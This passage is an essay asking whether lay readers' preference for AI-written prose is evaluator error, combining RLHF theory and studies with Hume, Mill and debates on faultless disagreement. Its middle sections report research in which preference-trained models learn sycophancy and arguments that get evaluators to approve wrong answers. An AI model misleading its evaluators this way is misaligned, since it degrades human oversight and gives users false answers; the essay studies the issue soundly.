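# Whether disagreement over literary quality counts as evaluator error

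## What evaluator error means when a task has a right answer

Evaluator error is a verdict that is wrong by a standard the evaluator was supposed to meet. In a disagreement, two people judge the same thing differently, and neither has necessarily made a mistake. Error and disagreement can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a general reader, recruited without regard to literary training, reads two short passages without knowing who or what wrote them and prefers the one from an AI system. A writer with graduate training reads the same pair and calls the AI passage bad. Their different verdicts don't establish whether the first reader erred.

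Blind comparisons can produce this split, and whether it counts as evaluator error matters because developers train language models on ordinary people's preferences. If those people are mistaken about prose, training passes the mistake on to the model, but if they only like different things than writers do, training gives them what they like. AI research already has an account of evaluators who approve bad outputs, but it comes from tasks such as reading comprehension and programming, where an output is right or wrong. Those tasks make it easier to see what someone must know before saying that an evaluator erred.

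### Preference training and the reward model

Preference training trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model imitating people, rate highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *One Bias After Another* (2026) still describes as a popular way to control how language models behave. People first compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A training run needs far more judgments than people can supply, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model scores each new answer, and the developer adjusts the language model until its answers score higher.

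Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the mathematics of both stages. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers. The most widely used formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the chance that a rater prefers A as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises a response's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Training the reward model means finding the scores that best reproduce the raters' choices, and the formula has no term for truth or quality.

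In the second stage the developer maximises the expected score, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. An idealised version of this problem has an exact solution, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how strongly the developer optimises for it. A one-point lead in score multiplies an answer's odds relative to a rival by about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 20 at β = 3. Shapira and colleagues prove from this that a trait becomes more common after training, whether or not anyone wanted it, exactly when it correlates positively with e^(βr) among the original model's answers. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user already believes even when the belief is false. If raters favour answers that agree with them, agreement will earn a higher reward,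 and optimisation will produce more of it.

They also distinguish rewards that check correctness directly from rewards based on preferences, a distinction that matters for literature. If a direct check, such as a proof checker or a set of program tests, rewards wrong outputs, the specification is at fault, since a correct checker would have told good outputs from bad. When the reward comes from preferences, a tilt toward some trait is only what they call "a statistical footprint" of the raters' choices, and it cannot show on its own that the raters chose badly. In the case of sycophancy, the evidence that they did is a fact independent of the ratings, that the user's belief is false.

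### An experiment on approval and correctness

Approval-gaming is a trained model's gain in human approval without a matching gain in what the approval was meant to track. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to demonstrate it with real evaluators. The paper separates three quantities. True correctness is what the developer wants, such as the right answer to a question or a working program. Human approval is the verdict of individual people with limited time. The training reward is an automatic stand-in for human approval that takes little enough computation to run many times. Training raises the training reward directly, and the developer hopes the other two will rise with it.

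The experiment had a reading task and a programming task. In the reading task, a model received a long passage and a question with two possible answers, chose one, and wrote an argument for it. An evaluator then had three minutes, with access to the passage, to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a program for a competition-style problem. The evaluator had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could write and run test cases. Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each task and collected verdicts on outputs from the model before and after preference training, without telling evaluators which was which.

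For the reading task, the researchers tried two training rewards. One came from a task-specific reward model that imitated earlier human verdicts on answers and arguments. The other came from a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two models. The programming task had no large collection of human verdicts, so they based a substitute on a pilot in which evaluators had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. They rewarded a program when it passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

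The 35 evaluators for reading were native English speakers, most of whom said they were teachers, writers, editors or college students. The 10 for programming were students of computer science or electronic engineering. The researchers had first run a trial phase and dropped people for low accuracy, careless work or blind agreement with the model. Each evaluator stated a confidence of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% that the output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval. The error rate is the share of all verdicts that were wrong, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved. The researchers calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both the earlier and the later model had got wrong, so that a change in which questions the model failed could not distort it.

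| Setting | Change in approval | Error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The model's wrong outputs had become harder to catch because its arguments were more coherent and its programs were harder to follow. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more often than they would have been by guessing at random.

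The false positive rate can rise a long way while approval rises only a little, because approval also counts the verdicts on right outputs. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), which concerns the training of models on mathematics, gives the relation for an automatic checker that passes every right answer:

ρ = α + (1 − α)ε.

Here α is the share of answers that are right, ε the false positive rate, and ρ the share that pass. If half the answers are right and ε is 0.4, then 70% pass. If ε rises to 0.6, 80% pass, even though the answers are the same. The equation leaves out the right answers that human evaluators reject, so it illustrates the results in the table but does not reproduce them.

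Wen and colleagues checked some simpler explanations. The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. Evaluators also kept trying. Those on the reading task used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). When the researchers trained models directly on true correctness and repeated the human evaluation on 160 of the questions, correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made wrong outputs convincing.

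In the programming task, different evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63 but with the full set of program tests at only 0.49, presumably because the evaluators took the same shortcuts. Evaluators can therefore agree because they share a mistake, and detecting it requires a check other than their agreement.

### Where the answer key came from

In this experiment, researchers marked an evaluator right or wrong against an answer key. Machine-learning papers call the verdicts in such a key gold labels. The key for the reading task consists of human judgments, though the name suggests hard fact. For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, to compose multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. Three or five other people then read each passage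 with no time limit and answered the questions. Their majority vote set the key, even when it differed from the question writer's intended answer, as it did in 274 of 7,620 cases (about 4%).

The "right answer" in the reading task is the answer that most careful readers gave, but Pang and colleagues did more than take a poll. They asked the annotators whether each question had a single best answer, and threw out questions that a majority called ambiguous or unanswerable or for which no answer won a majority. This left 6,737 questions. They also tested the answer key on a sample of 367 questions, and the majority vote of three new readers matched it on 93.5% of them (97.0% of the easy ones and 89.1% of the hard ones). A question counted as hard if most people got it wrong when they had only 45 seconds. About half the final collection is hard, so hurried readers often miss answers that readers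 with more time agree on.

The same annotators also judged how much of the passage a person needs to answer each question and which wrong option is the best decoy. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, with 0 at chance level and 1 at perfect agreement. Its typical value was 0.71 for the comprehension questions, 0.12 for the amount of passage needed and 0.21 for the best decoy. The same people reading the same texts agreed far more about what the passage said than about the matters Pang and colleagues call more subjective. A majority vote can produce an answer to any question. Whether that answer should serve as a key depends on how far independent readers converge on it and whether the text gives them a basis for agreeing.

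The annotators who set the answer key were much like the evaluators it marked wrong, but they worked under different conditions. The annotators had about 50 to 60 minutes for one passage and its 20 questions, with nobody arguing for an answer, while the evaluators had three minutes per question and a model's argument in front of them. This makes it easier to accept that the evaluators were wrong, because that judgment does not depend on the annotators having better taste or insight. With an hour and no model arguing for an answer, most of the evaluators would probably have chosen as the annotators did.

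The programming key can also be wrong, because people wrote its tests (an average of 34 per problem), even though a computer runs them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports an audit of 2,821 cases in which training had rewarded a program that further tests classed as faulty. On inspection, only 1,342 of them (47.6%, with an uncertainty range of 36.4 to 60.5%) contained code that was actually wrong. The rest included acceptable code that a defective test had rejected, test inputs that the problem did not allow, and programs that ran out of time. Fallible tests can still serve as a key if someone can check and correct them against the problem itself.

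### What later work left standing

Wen and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter models built on Llama 2 and DeepSeek Coder. Both were small when the paper appeared and are now long out of date, so the experiment is only of historical interest as a measurement of what language models do. It has also drawn a serious technical objection.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that in the reading task the reward model had scored answers and arguments without access to the story. It could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check whether it was true. The model being trained also lacked most of the story, because the code cut each passage from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to fewer than 500. By their estimate, 86 to 88% of the shortened passages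 no longer contained enough to settle the question. A model in that position cannot learn to be right, so it can only learn to be persuasive. They then re-ran the training with the general reward, using the full story, a newer model and instructions to reason before answering, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the earlier pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return.

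The original researchers replied that the missing information was part of the design, since real evaluators cannot check long texts either. That describes many evaluators fairly, but the paper had presented its set-up as standard practice, and the only hint that the story was absent is in an appendix listing the reward model's inputs. Chandna and colleagues have the stronger argument. The experiment is weak evidence that ordinary preference training makes models misleading, and its effect sizes are probably too large. But their objection only lightly covers the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and they did not repeat the human study. They also accept the general risk, and say that it has already appeared in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

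The objection matters less for the present question than for AI safety, because it concerns why the model came to write persuasive arguments for wrong answers. The human evaluators did have the passage, and the bugs did not affect the answer key, which stayed the same before and after. Whatever produced the arguments, people accepted more wrong answers after reading them, and those verdicts were errors according to the key.

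*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a study in which high-school graduates judged a model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half the answers were right and half wrong, and each condition had 25 people. Adding an argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 60.9% to 75.0%. The paper's accuracy figures imply that it also raised acceptance of wrong answers, from about 53% to about 58%. Palod and colleagues describe such explanations as persuasive but not informative. The results are more favorable than that description, since acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones, and a five-point difference in so small a group may be chance. When the explanation gave arguments on both sides, acceptance of wrong answers fell to about 47%. The study tests explanations and not training,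 so it supports only the claim that a good argument can persuade someone to accept a wrong answer they are unable to check.

*Mining or Synthesis?* reports that the more attempts a model needed before a fallible checker passed one of its solutions, the more likely that solution was to be wrong. Human experts re-examined passing solutions and found that the checker had wrongly passed 28% of them where few attempts had been needed and 49% where many had.

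### What a charge of error needs

When researchers say that an evaluator erred on a reading question, they rely first on a standard that makes an answer wrong regardless of who endorses it. For most comprehension questions, the passage supplies that standard. If a story states or clearly implies what a character fears, a reader who picks another answer is wrong. The annotators' votes are evidence of what the story establishes but do not determine it, so a majority could in principle be mistaken. This is also why it made sense to discard questions that the passage left open.

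The standard must also be independent of the verdict being judged. Pang and colleagues published their key years before the experiment, and the evaluators' votes played no part in it. If the researchers had defined the right answer as whatever the evaluators approved, the false positive rate would have been zero by definition. It is also a mistake to treat a verdict as wrong merely because someone else's differs, since the disagreement would be the only evidence of error and would count equally against both evaluators. An independent standard can still involve human judgment, as the reading key and the program tests both do, but it must be possible to find out what the standard requires without first assuming that the evaluator is wrong.

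Even when a standard is sound and independent, failing to meet it is an evaluator error only for someone answerable to that standard. The evaluators in the reading task had agreed to look for the correct answer, and they earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Someone who skims the same story on a train and misunderstands the plot is also wrong, but has not failed at a task. A person can be answerable because of a job, an explicit instruction, or what they claim in giving the verdict. For the general reader comparing two passages, that claim depends on the question. If the question was "Which do you prefer?", an honest answer reports a preference, and a writer's different preference does not make the report false. If it was "Which is better written?", the answer makes a claim about the prose, and anyone who calls that claim an error still has to say by what standard.

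## The view that the readers were misled

One answer is that the standard is the verdict of the people best placed to judge. If so, a general reader who prefers the AI passage in a blind comparison has made the kind of mistake people make when they are hurried or inexperienced, and the expert readers' disapproval is evidence of it. This view does not require literary quality to be a property of a text in the way that its length is. Its classic statement is *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) by the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who thought that beauty exists only in the mind of the person who feels it and asked how one person's taste could still be better than another's.

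### Hume's true judges

Hume starts from two common-sense views that conflict. The first is that there is no disputing about tastes. An opinion about a matter of fact refers to something outside the person who holds it, so only one of a thousand conflicting opinions can be true. A feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand people can feel differently about the same poem without any of them being wrong.

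The second is that some comparisons are not open to serious dispute. Hume's example is John Ogilby, a seventeenth-century translator and minor poet, and John Milton. He writes that anyone who called them equals would seem as extravagant as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife. A few people may prefer Ogilby, but nobody pays attention to their taste. People accept that all tastes are equal when two works are close in merit, but not when the works are far apart.

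Hume thought it just as clear that the essayist Joseph Addison was far better than John Bunyan, who wrote *The Pilgrim's Progress*. Few critics today would agree. Milton still ranks above Ogilby, so Hume's general point survives, but educated people can evidently feel certain of a ranking that later generations abandon. Expert readers who see a vast difference in quality between two short passages therefore need some support besides their certainty.

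To explain how a feeling can go wrong, Hume compares taste with the senses. A man with a fever does not trust his palate. Hume argues that human nature similarly disposes readers to like some qualities in writing and dislike others, and that when they don't, the cause is usually a defect in the reader or in the conditions of reading. His evidence is that Homer, who pleased Athens and Rome, still pleased Paris and London two thousand years later. On this account, the fault in a bad verdict lies in how the feeling came about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* explains that even the worst critic says nothing false in ranking one work above another.

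Hume lists five marks of a true judge and describes what happens without them:

- Delicate sentiment, or delicacy of taste, is the ability to notice small qualities when they are mixed with others. Readers without it respond only to the most obvious features.
- Practice is long experience of a particular art, and it includes going through the work in question more than once. An unpractised reader's verdict is confused and hesitant.
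- Comparison means having weighed many works of the same kind. Even a crude painting has some merit, so a person who has seen nothing better will admire it.
- Freedom from prejudice means considering only the work, without friendship or rivalry towards its author, and from the point of view of its intended audience.
- Strong sense is the reasoning that shows how the parts of a work fit together and whether they serve its purpose.

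The joint verdict of people with all five is the standard of taste. Hume thinks such people are rare.

### The key in the barrel

Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two kinsmen of Sancho Panza taste the wine in a large barrel. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other of iron, and everyone laughs at them. When the barrel is empty, there is an old key on a leather strap at the bottom.

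In the story, the key in the barrel confirms a taste that most people had not noticed. Anyone could see the key, and it would have been there whatever the kinsmen had said. A charge of error needs this kind of independent evidence. But Windsor (2023) points out in *Not Circular*, a study of Hume's essay, that the key confirms only that there was iron and leather in the wine, not that a trace of either makes wine worse.

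Hume appeals to general rules of composition, which he regards as observations about what has pleased people in many countries and periods. A good critic can use them to win an argument with a bad one. The good critic states a principle and illustrates it with examples in which the bad critic already feels its effect. He then shows that the same principle applies to the disputed work, where the bad critic had felt nothing, so the bad critic has to conclude that the fault is his own.

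Suppose a reader has picked a passage full of metaphors. An expert shows her a metaphor so muddled that she laughs at it, and she agrees that a comparison ought to convey something about the thing it describes. When they return to her passage, she finds that four of its six metaphors convey nothing either. Her own taste now counts against her choice. The view that readers were misled is most persuasive in this form, because the reader does not have to defer to anyone.

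Windsor thinks Hume claims too much when he says the bad critic *must* give in, because a rule of art gives only a reason that other considerations can defeat. In Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*, one disciple's hand is too large, which is a fault in an Italian baroque painting but might not be one in a cubist work. Hume himself concedes more when he discusses the features critics condemn in the poet Ariosto: "If they are found to please, they cannot be faults." Taken alone, that sentence would favour the general readers, because if hundreds of them enjoyed a kind of metaphor, the rule against it would have to be wrong.

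Hume can avoid this conclusion because he counts a pleasure as evidence only if the reader is calm and attentive and the pleasure lasts. He says that a "florid and superficial" kind of beauty pleases at first but soon palls. If AI prose has this kind of beauty, the readers who chose it should like it less when they reread it.

### Mill's competent judges

In chapter 2 of *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill offers a different test, which he uses to argue that some pleasures are better in kind than others, not just longer or more intense. For Mill, the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, regardless of any feeling that they ought to prefer it. Only people who know both are competent to judge, and if they disagree, the majority's verdict is final. Someone who knows only one can say that he enjoys it but not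 how it compares with the other.

Mill's test suits the dispute over AI prose because every expert reader was once untrained. Experts presumably remember enjoying the kind of writing they now reject, while many general readers have never had the pleasure that experts get from a difficult or understated passage. On Mill's view, a general reader who reads both texts in a blind comparison is qualified to judge between them only if she can enjoy what each one offers.

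This requirement may also disqualify some experts. Mill wants judges who are equally able to enjoy both pleasures, and a writer who has spent years learning to cut ornament from her drafts may no longer be able to enjoy ornament at all. Mill worries about the opposite loss. He says the capacity for higher pleasures is a tender plant that dies from lack of use, and that people who seem to abandon the higher for the lower have usually lost the ability to enjoy the higher. This explanation is plausible for some people, but a follower of Mill could use it to dismiss almost any counterexample. If a well-read person still prefers the easier passage, he can always say that she has lost the capacity to enjoy the other. Without separate evidence of that loss, her preference should count as a competent judge's vote.

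### A quick choice between two excerpts

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared excerpts by writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes with excerpts by three AI models. Each excerpt was up to 450 words long and imitated the style of one of 50 award-winning authors. Twenty-eight MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers saw the excerpts in pairs, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. They judged which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. General readers tended to choose the AI excerpt as the better written.

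An excerpt of that length takes about two minutes to read. Hume says that a first reading brings a "flutter or hurry of thought" that makes it hard to see how the parts relate and to discern the true character of the style. He would not accept anyone's verdict on an important work after one reading. A person who chooses quickly and has read little contemporary literary fiction lacks practice and has few similar passages to compare with the excerpt. An image that an experienced reader has met a hundred times may strike her as fresh. She may also miss small failures of sense or tone that a reader with delicacy of taste would notice. Mill would add that she has chosen between a pleasure she knows and one she has hardly tried.

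She is no worse off than the experts on two of Hume's marks, though. Concealing the source removes the most obvious prejudice for both groups, and 450 words give nobody much chance to apply strong sense to the design of a whole book. The case against her therefore rests on practice, comparison and delicacy, and it applies to this particular reader, not to all 516. The label "college-educated" does not indicate how much a person has read, and some general readers probably know more contemporary fiction than some recent graduates of writing programmes.

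The word "misled" suggests that the readers were not only inexperienced but also drawn in by features of the text that appeal to people who don't look closely. Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* makes this claim about AI prose. The post discusses fiction by two language models, one an experimental OpenAI system, and supposes that both learned through RLHF from raters with minimal literary training. It argues that a low-capacity model under strong pressure to do well will then learn "cheap tricks that work well on untrained readers". Its example is a sentence that calls a woman's lips "the whispering echo of a granite conundrum", which sounds literary but is hard to connect with lips.

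The example suits Hume's purposes, since a reader can check for herself whether the metaphor describes anything. The explanation of how such sentences arise is weaker. It is a guess about the training of two models now well out of date, and it may not apply to stronger models because it depends partly on the low capacity of those two.

### A recent defence of expert authority

In *A Defense of Judgment* (2021), the literary scholar Michael Clune defends expert taste and argues that professors of literature should openly claim the authority to say which works are worth reading. According to a review in Public Books, *Do the Humanities Need Experts or Skeptics?*, Clune takes from Hume the idea that taste is a sensitivity people learn. On this view, experts judge better because of their education, which is compatible with a belief in human equality. Clune also takes from Mill the idea that some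 desires are better than others, and uses it to oppose a commercial culture in which consumer preference is the only measure of value. He thinks a reader who does not yet enjoy a great work can suspect that her preferences could be better and try to improve them.

Clune also draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge, which experts have but cannot fully put into words. Beginners in any field have to imitate experts before they understand what the experts are doing, so an expert's reasons for a verdict will not be immediately clear to outsiders. For example, hardly anyone enjoys a great opera the first time, but that doesn't show that the opera is bad.

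The comparison with other kinds of expertise is fair, but it gives up the rules that Hume relied on. PopMatters quotes Clune as rooting judgment "not in fundamental principles or rules, but in experience". Hume needed rules because, like the key in the barrel, they could show outsiders that an expert was right. If outsiders need years of training to follow an expert's reasons, the expert can't show them this in the meantime. Clune replies that other experts and the work itself keep each expert in check. Agreement among experts is some evidence, but people with the same training can share a blind spot, as the programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment apparently did.

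Chicago Review's *Ideas as Aesthetics* objects to Clune's claim that academic training now supplies the qualities of Hume's best critics. Most literary scholars are historians and interpreters, the review argues, and many of the great critics, such as Samuel Johnson and T. S. Eliot, were writers first. This objection has little force against Chakrabarty and colleagues' expert readers, who trained in writing. The review also objects that people who uphold a standard are badly placed to see the merits of work that departs from it, and this does apply to the expert readers. Much like Hume in his argument with the bad critic, the review concludes that readers should accept a critic's judgment when the critic has given them something they can test against their own experience, not because of the critic's authority.

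### Whether the standard is circular

A common objection to Hume is that his standard is circular. It defines good works as those that true judges approve and true judges as people who approve good works, so nobody can identify either without already knowing the other. Discussions of AI fiction can easily become circular in the same way. Thing of Things' *AIs can beat human fiction writers*, a blog post about a blind test, asks how many readers are "genuinely discerning" and answers that sadly few are, judging by the post that reported the test. If the only sign that readers lack discernment is that they liked the AI stories, their lack of discernment can't show that they were wrong to like them.

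Hume's defenders reply that most of the five marks can be checked without first settling which works are good. Strong sense and freedom from prejudice concern reasoning, and people show them in many matters besides art. Peter Kivy, whose 1967 paper is the usual starting point for this debate, thought that practice and comparison did depend on knowing which works were good. Windsor disagrees, arguing that a judge needs to have read widely, including bad works, because someone who had read only masterpieces could not say how bad a bad book was. An interviewer could find out how much a person has read without ranking any of the books.

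Delicacy is harder, because it is the ability to notice the qualities that make a work better or worse. Kivy suggested inferring it from a person's general emotional sensitivity, but Windsor sees little reason to expect that people who feel strongly about events in life will also notice fine detail in art. His solution relies on the test of time. Some works have pleased people across many generations, without anyone first having to identify the true judges. The rules of art come from those works, and they identify qualities that most people notice in large amounts. A person has delicacy if he can detect those qualities in small amounts and mixed with other things.

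This answers the charge of circularity but makes the standard hard to apply to new writing. An AI passage and a human passage written for the same experiment have no history of admirers, so the test of time can be applied to them only through rules drawn from older books. The position is stronger when the human texts are old, because a critic of the readers can then point to a reputation that today's experts did not create. *Technologies of Literature*, an article by literary scholars, discusses such a case, a 2024 study in which non-expert readers generally preferred AI poems in the style of canonical poets to poems by the poets themselves. However, the article notes that the readers rated the poems on preselected categories such as creativity and atmosphere, and a reader can give a poem a high mark for atmosphere without judging it the better poem.

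The test of time is also less steady than Hume supposed. Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and recovered his reputation only in the early twentieth, with a critic's help. Windsor replies that it does not matter who starts the revival as long as the wider public comes to agree, but this leaves unclear how long to wait before judging whether the public agrees.

Kivy raised a second problem, a regress. Saying that a judge has "good sense" is partly praise, so someone can ask what standard makes that quality good in a judge of literature. Hume thinks everyone will agree that it is good. Windsor doubts this and suggests that there may be several "worlds" of shared taste, each with its own principles and qualified judges. Public Books describes a similar idea in the work of the philosopher Dominic McIver Lopes, whose experts include a gardener and a teenager who conserves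 video games. If Windsor and Lopes are right, MFA-trained readers have no special authority over someone who reads romances and judges a passage as a romance. They have more authority when the task is to write like an award-winning literary author, because the passage then belongs to the world they know. Even a reader who accepts all of this can ask, as the philosopher Jerrold Levinson did, why she should care what ideal critics like.

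### The differences Hume calls blameless

Hume himself limits how far his standard applies. Some differences of taste come from temperament or age, and others from the manners of a time and place, and he calls these blameless on both sides. A reader's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. Some readers prefer concise or simple writing, while others prefer ornament or "a copious, rich, and harmonious expression". Hume says no standard can decide between such preferences, and that a critic who approves of only one kind of writing and condemns the rest is making an error.

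This exception covers much of the present dispute. If experts reject an AI passage for being ornate or sentimental and a general reader likes it for the same reasons, Hume would probably call the difference innocent. A writer who treated all ornament as a fault would be the one in error. The exception does not cover a reader who liked an ornate sentence without noticing that it made no sense, or who missed a contradiction between the first paragraph and the last, because temperament does not excuse those oversights.

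Two people can choose the same AI excerpt, one because she enjoys rich prose and has read it carefully, the other because she skimmed it and thought it sounded like literature. Under Hume's theory, only the second choice is faulty. A count of preferences doesn't distinguish the two, so a researcher would have to ask the readers for their reasons or give them more time.

Expert readers have temperaments too, which affects what their joint verdict can be. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) argues that the joint verdict of true judges sets the standard because it takes in their blameless differences, not because they converge on one answer, as is usually assumed. Suppose that 20 of 28 expert readers preferred the human passage and 8 preferred the AI one, and that all 28 had Hume's five marks. Under Mill's majority rule, the 20 would settle the matter.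 On this reading of Hume, the preferences of the 8 are as much a part of the standard as those of the 20, and a general reader who agreed with the 8 would not be in error merely because most experts chose differently.

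## The view that the readers only have different tastes

Another answer extends Hume's exception for blameless differences to the whole dispute. On this view, when a general reader likes the AI passage and a trained writer rejects it, nothing makes either response the correct one. The writer's training explains her response but doesn't make it a standard for judging anyone else's.

Many people already talk about taste this way. Three Quarks Daily's *Accounting for Taste* (2024) observes that someone may call a preference for bodice-rippers crude and still hesitate to say that nineteenth-century Russian novels are inherently better. Yet people who disagree about a book seem to contradict each other, which on most other subjects would mean that at least one of them is wrong.

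### A disagreement in which nobody is wrong

In *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), the philosopher Max Kölbel defines this kind of case as one in which one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia thinks Matisse is a better artist than Picasso, and Felicity thinks the opposite. Both know the paintings well and have thought about the question, and it seems each may hold the view she ought to hold.

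Kölbel does not claim that every dispute about taste is free of error. If two men disagree about which of two film stars was prettier, and one man has forgotten what one of the stars looked like, he may see from a photograph that he was wrong. The view is therefore strongest for people who have paid attention to what they are judging.

He also gives a short argument that faultless disagreement is impossible. Suppose a reader believes a passage is good and a critic believes it is not.

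1. If the passage is good, the critic believes something untrue.
2. If the passage is not good, the reader believes something untrue.
3. Either way, one of them believes something untrue.
4. It is a mistake to believe something untrue.
5. So one of them has made a mistake.

The argument that one side of a literary disagreement must be mistaken relies on only two principles besides ordinary logic, both hard to deny: "the passage is good" is true exactly when the passage is good, and believing something untrue is a mistake. But nothing in the argument is specific to literature, so it would also prove that when two people disagree about whether sardines are tasty, one of them must be wrong. It also doesn't show which side is wrong, so even someone who accepts it has no more reason to blame the reader than the critic.

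Philosophers who accept the conclusion are realists about taste. Kölbel objects that a plain realist cannot explain why people treat a dispute about sardines so differently from a dispute about how many people are in a room. A milder realism, which he finds in Crispin Wright's earlier work, allows that both people may have considered the evidence and reasoned properly even though one ends up with a false belief. Hu (2020) defends a version of this position in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, and Davis argues in *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers* that it has advantages over its rivals.

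If the milder realists are right, a general reader could be wrong about the passage without committing evaluator error, because she did everything anyone could ask of her. Kölbel finds this puzzling, since it is unclear what could make a belief about taste false when flawless thinking leads to it. Wright later tried to weaken the argument by giving up part of classical logic. This let him avoid saying that either person was mistaken, but he still had to deny that both were free of mistakes, which Kölbel considers no improvement.

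### What the reader and the critic might mean

On one view, neither the reader nor the critic is mistaken, because each verdict contains an implicit "for me". The reader means that the passage suits her taste and the critic means that it does not suit hers, so both speak truly. Kölbel calls this view indexical relativism, but it is more commonly called contextualism. Zakkou defends it at length in *Faultless Disagreement*, a later book with the same title as Kölbel's paper. If this view is right, the critic's verdict does not correct the reader's, just as one person's "I'm cold" does not correct another's "I'm warm".

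On this view, the reader avoids error only if the unstated standard behind "good" is her own. Kölbel lists other possible standards, including those of the speaker's group and of the experts her society recognises. If "good" meant "rated highly by our recognised experts", a reader who called the AI passage good would be wrong whenever those experts rejected it.

Kölbel's main objection concerns changes of mind. Suppose a man believes on Monday that Matisse is better than Picasso, and also that he prefers Matisse. By Wednesday, after looking at more paintings, he thinks his first belief was false, because Matisse is not better, and his second was true, because he did prefer Matisse on Monday. If both beliefs were only about his preferences, he could not be right that one was false and the other true. People who stop liking a novel do say they were wrong about it, and they don't mean they were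 wrong about having enjoyed it.

Kölbel prefers to make truth itself relative. On his view, the reader and the critic disagree about the same proposition, which is true from the reader's perspective and false from the critic's. He compares it to a tensed proposition, such as that it is raining, which on some accounts can change from true to false during the day while its content stays the same. He therefore revises the fourth step of the argument, so that it is a mistake to believe something that is untrue *from one's own perspective*. The reader and the critic can both avoid that mistake if their perspectives differ.

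John MacFarlane develops a related theory in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), in which the truth of a claim about taste depends on the standard of whoever is assessing it. The assessor may be the original speaker later on, so a woman whose taste has changed should take back what she once said about a book, although she did nothing wrong in saying it.

Under either theory, the critic and the reader can each correctly call the other's verdict false. The verdicts still contradict each other, but the contradiction matters much less. *Disagreement relativism and doxastic revision* argues that a faultless disagreement never rationally requires either side to reconsider. On this view, a general reader who learned that all 28 of Chakrabarty and colleagues' expert readers disliked her choice would not have to reconsider it.

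The philosopher Huw Price thinks a community could not talk like this for long. People argue because they assume one side must be wrong, and arguing leads them to share things that only one of them had noticed. Kölbel replies that the assumption can hold for some subjects and not for others. Children learn that they must agree with their teachers about the number of chairs in a room but not about whether chocolate ice cream is delicious. Kölbel seems right about chairs and ice cream, but a critic can accept his whole reply and still deny that judging prose is like judging ice cream.

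On a third view, expressivism, the verdict expresses an attitude, as applause does. A. J. Ayer held that such utterances are neither true nor false and that nobody can really dispute about value. Simon Blackburn's later version lets attitudes conflict logically, so that calling a passage good is inconsistent with calling it not good. Kölbel shows that the argument against faultless disagreement can then be restated without the word "true": if the passage is not good, it is a mistake to judge that it is. He concludes that expressivists must deny either that the two people disagree or that neither is at fault. Denying the disagreement matters little to the charge of evaluator error, because if the reader only expressed an attitude, she made no mistake, whether or not the critic's contrary attitude counts as disagreement. The two attitudes can still conflict in practice, as when a developer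 must choose one prose style for a model that both people will use.

None of these theories settles whether literary merit is a matter of taste. According to *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement*, philosophers have cited the same apparent cases of faultless disagreement both for and against contextualism, relativism and realism. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, argues that a realist can accept such cases. The theories show that the reader and the critic could both be free of error, but to show that they actually are, a defender of the reader has to look at how experts get their authority.

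### Smith and the other person's defects

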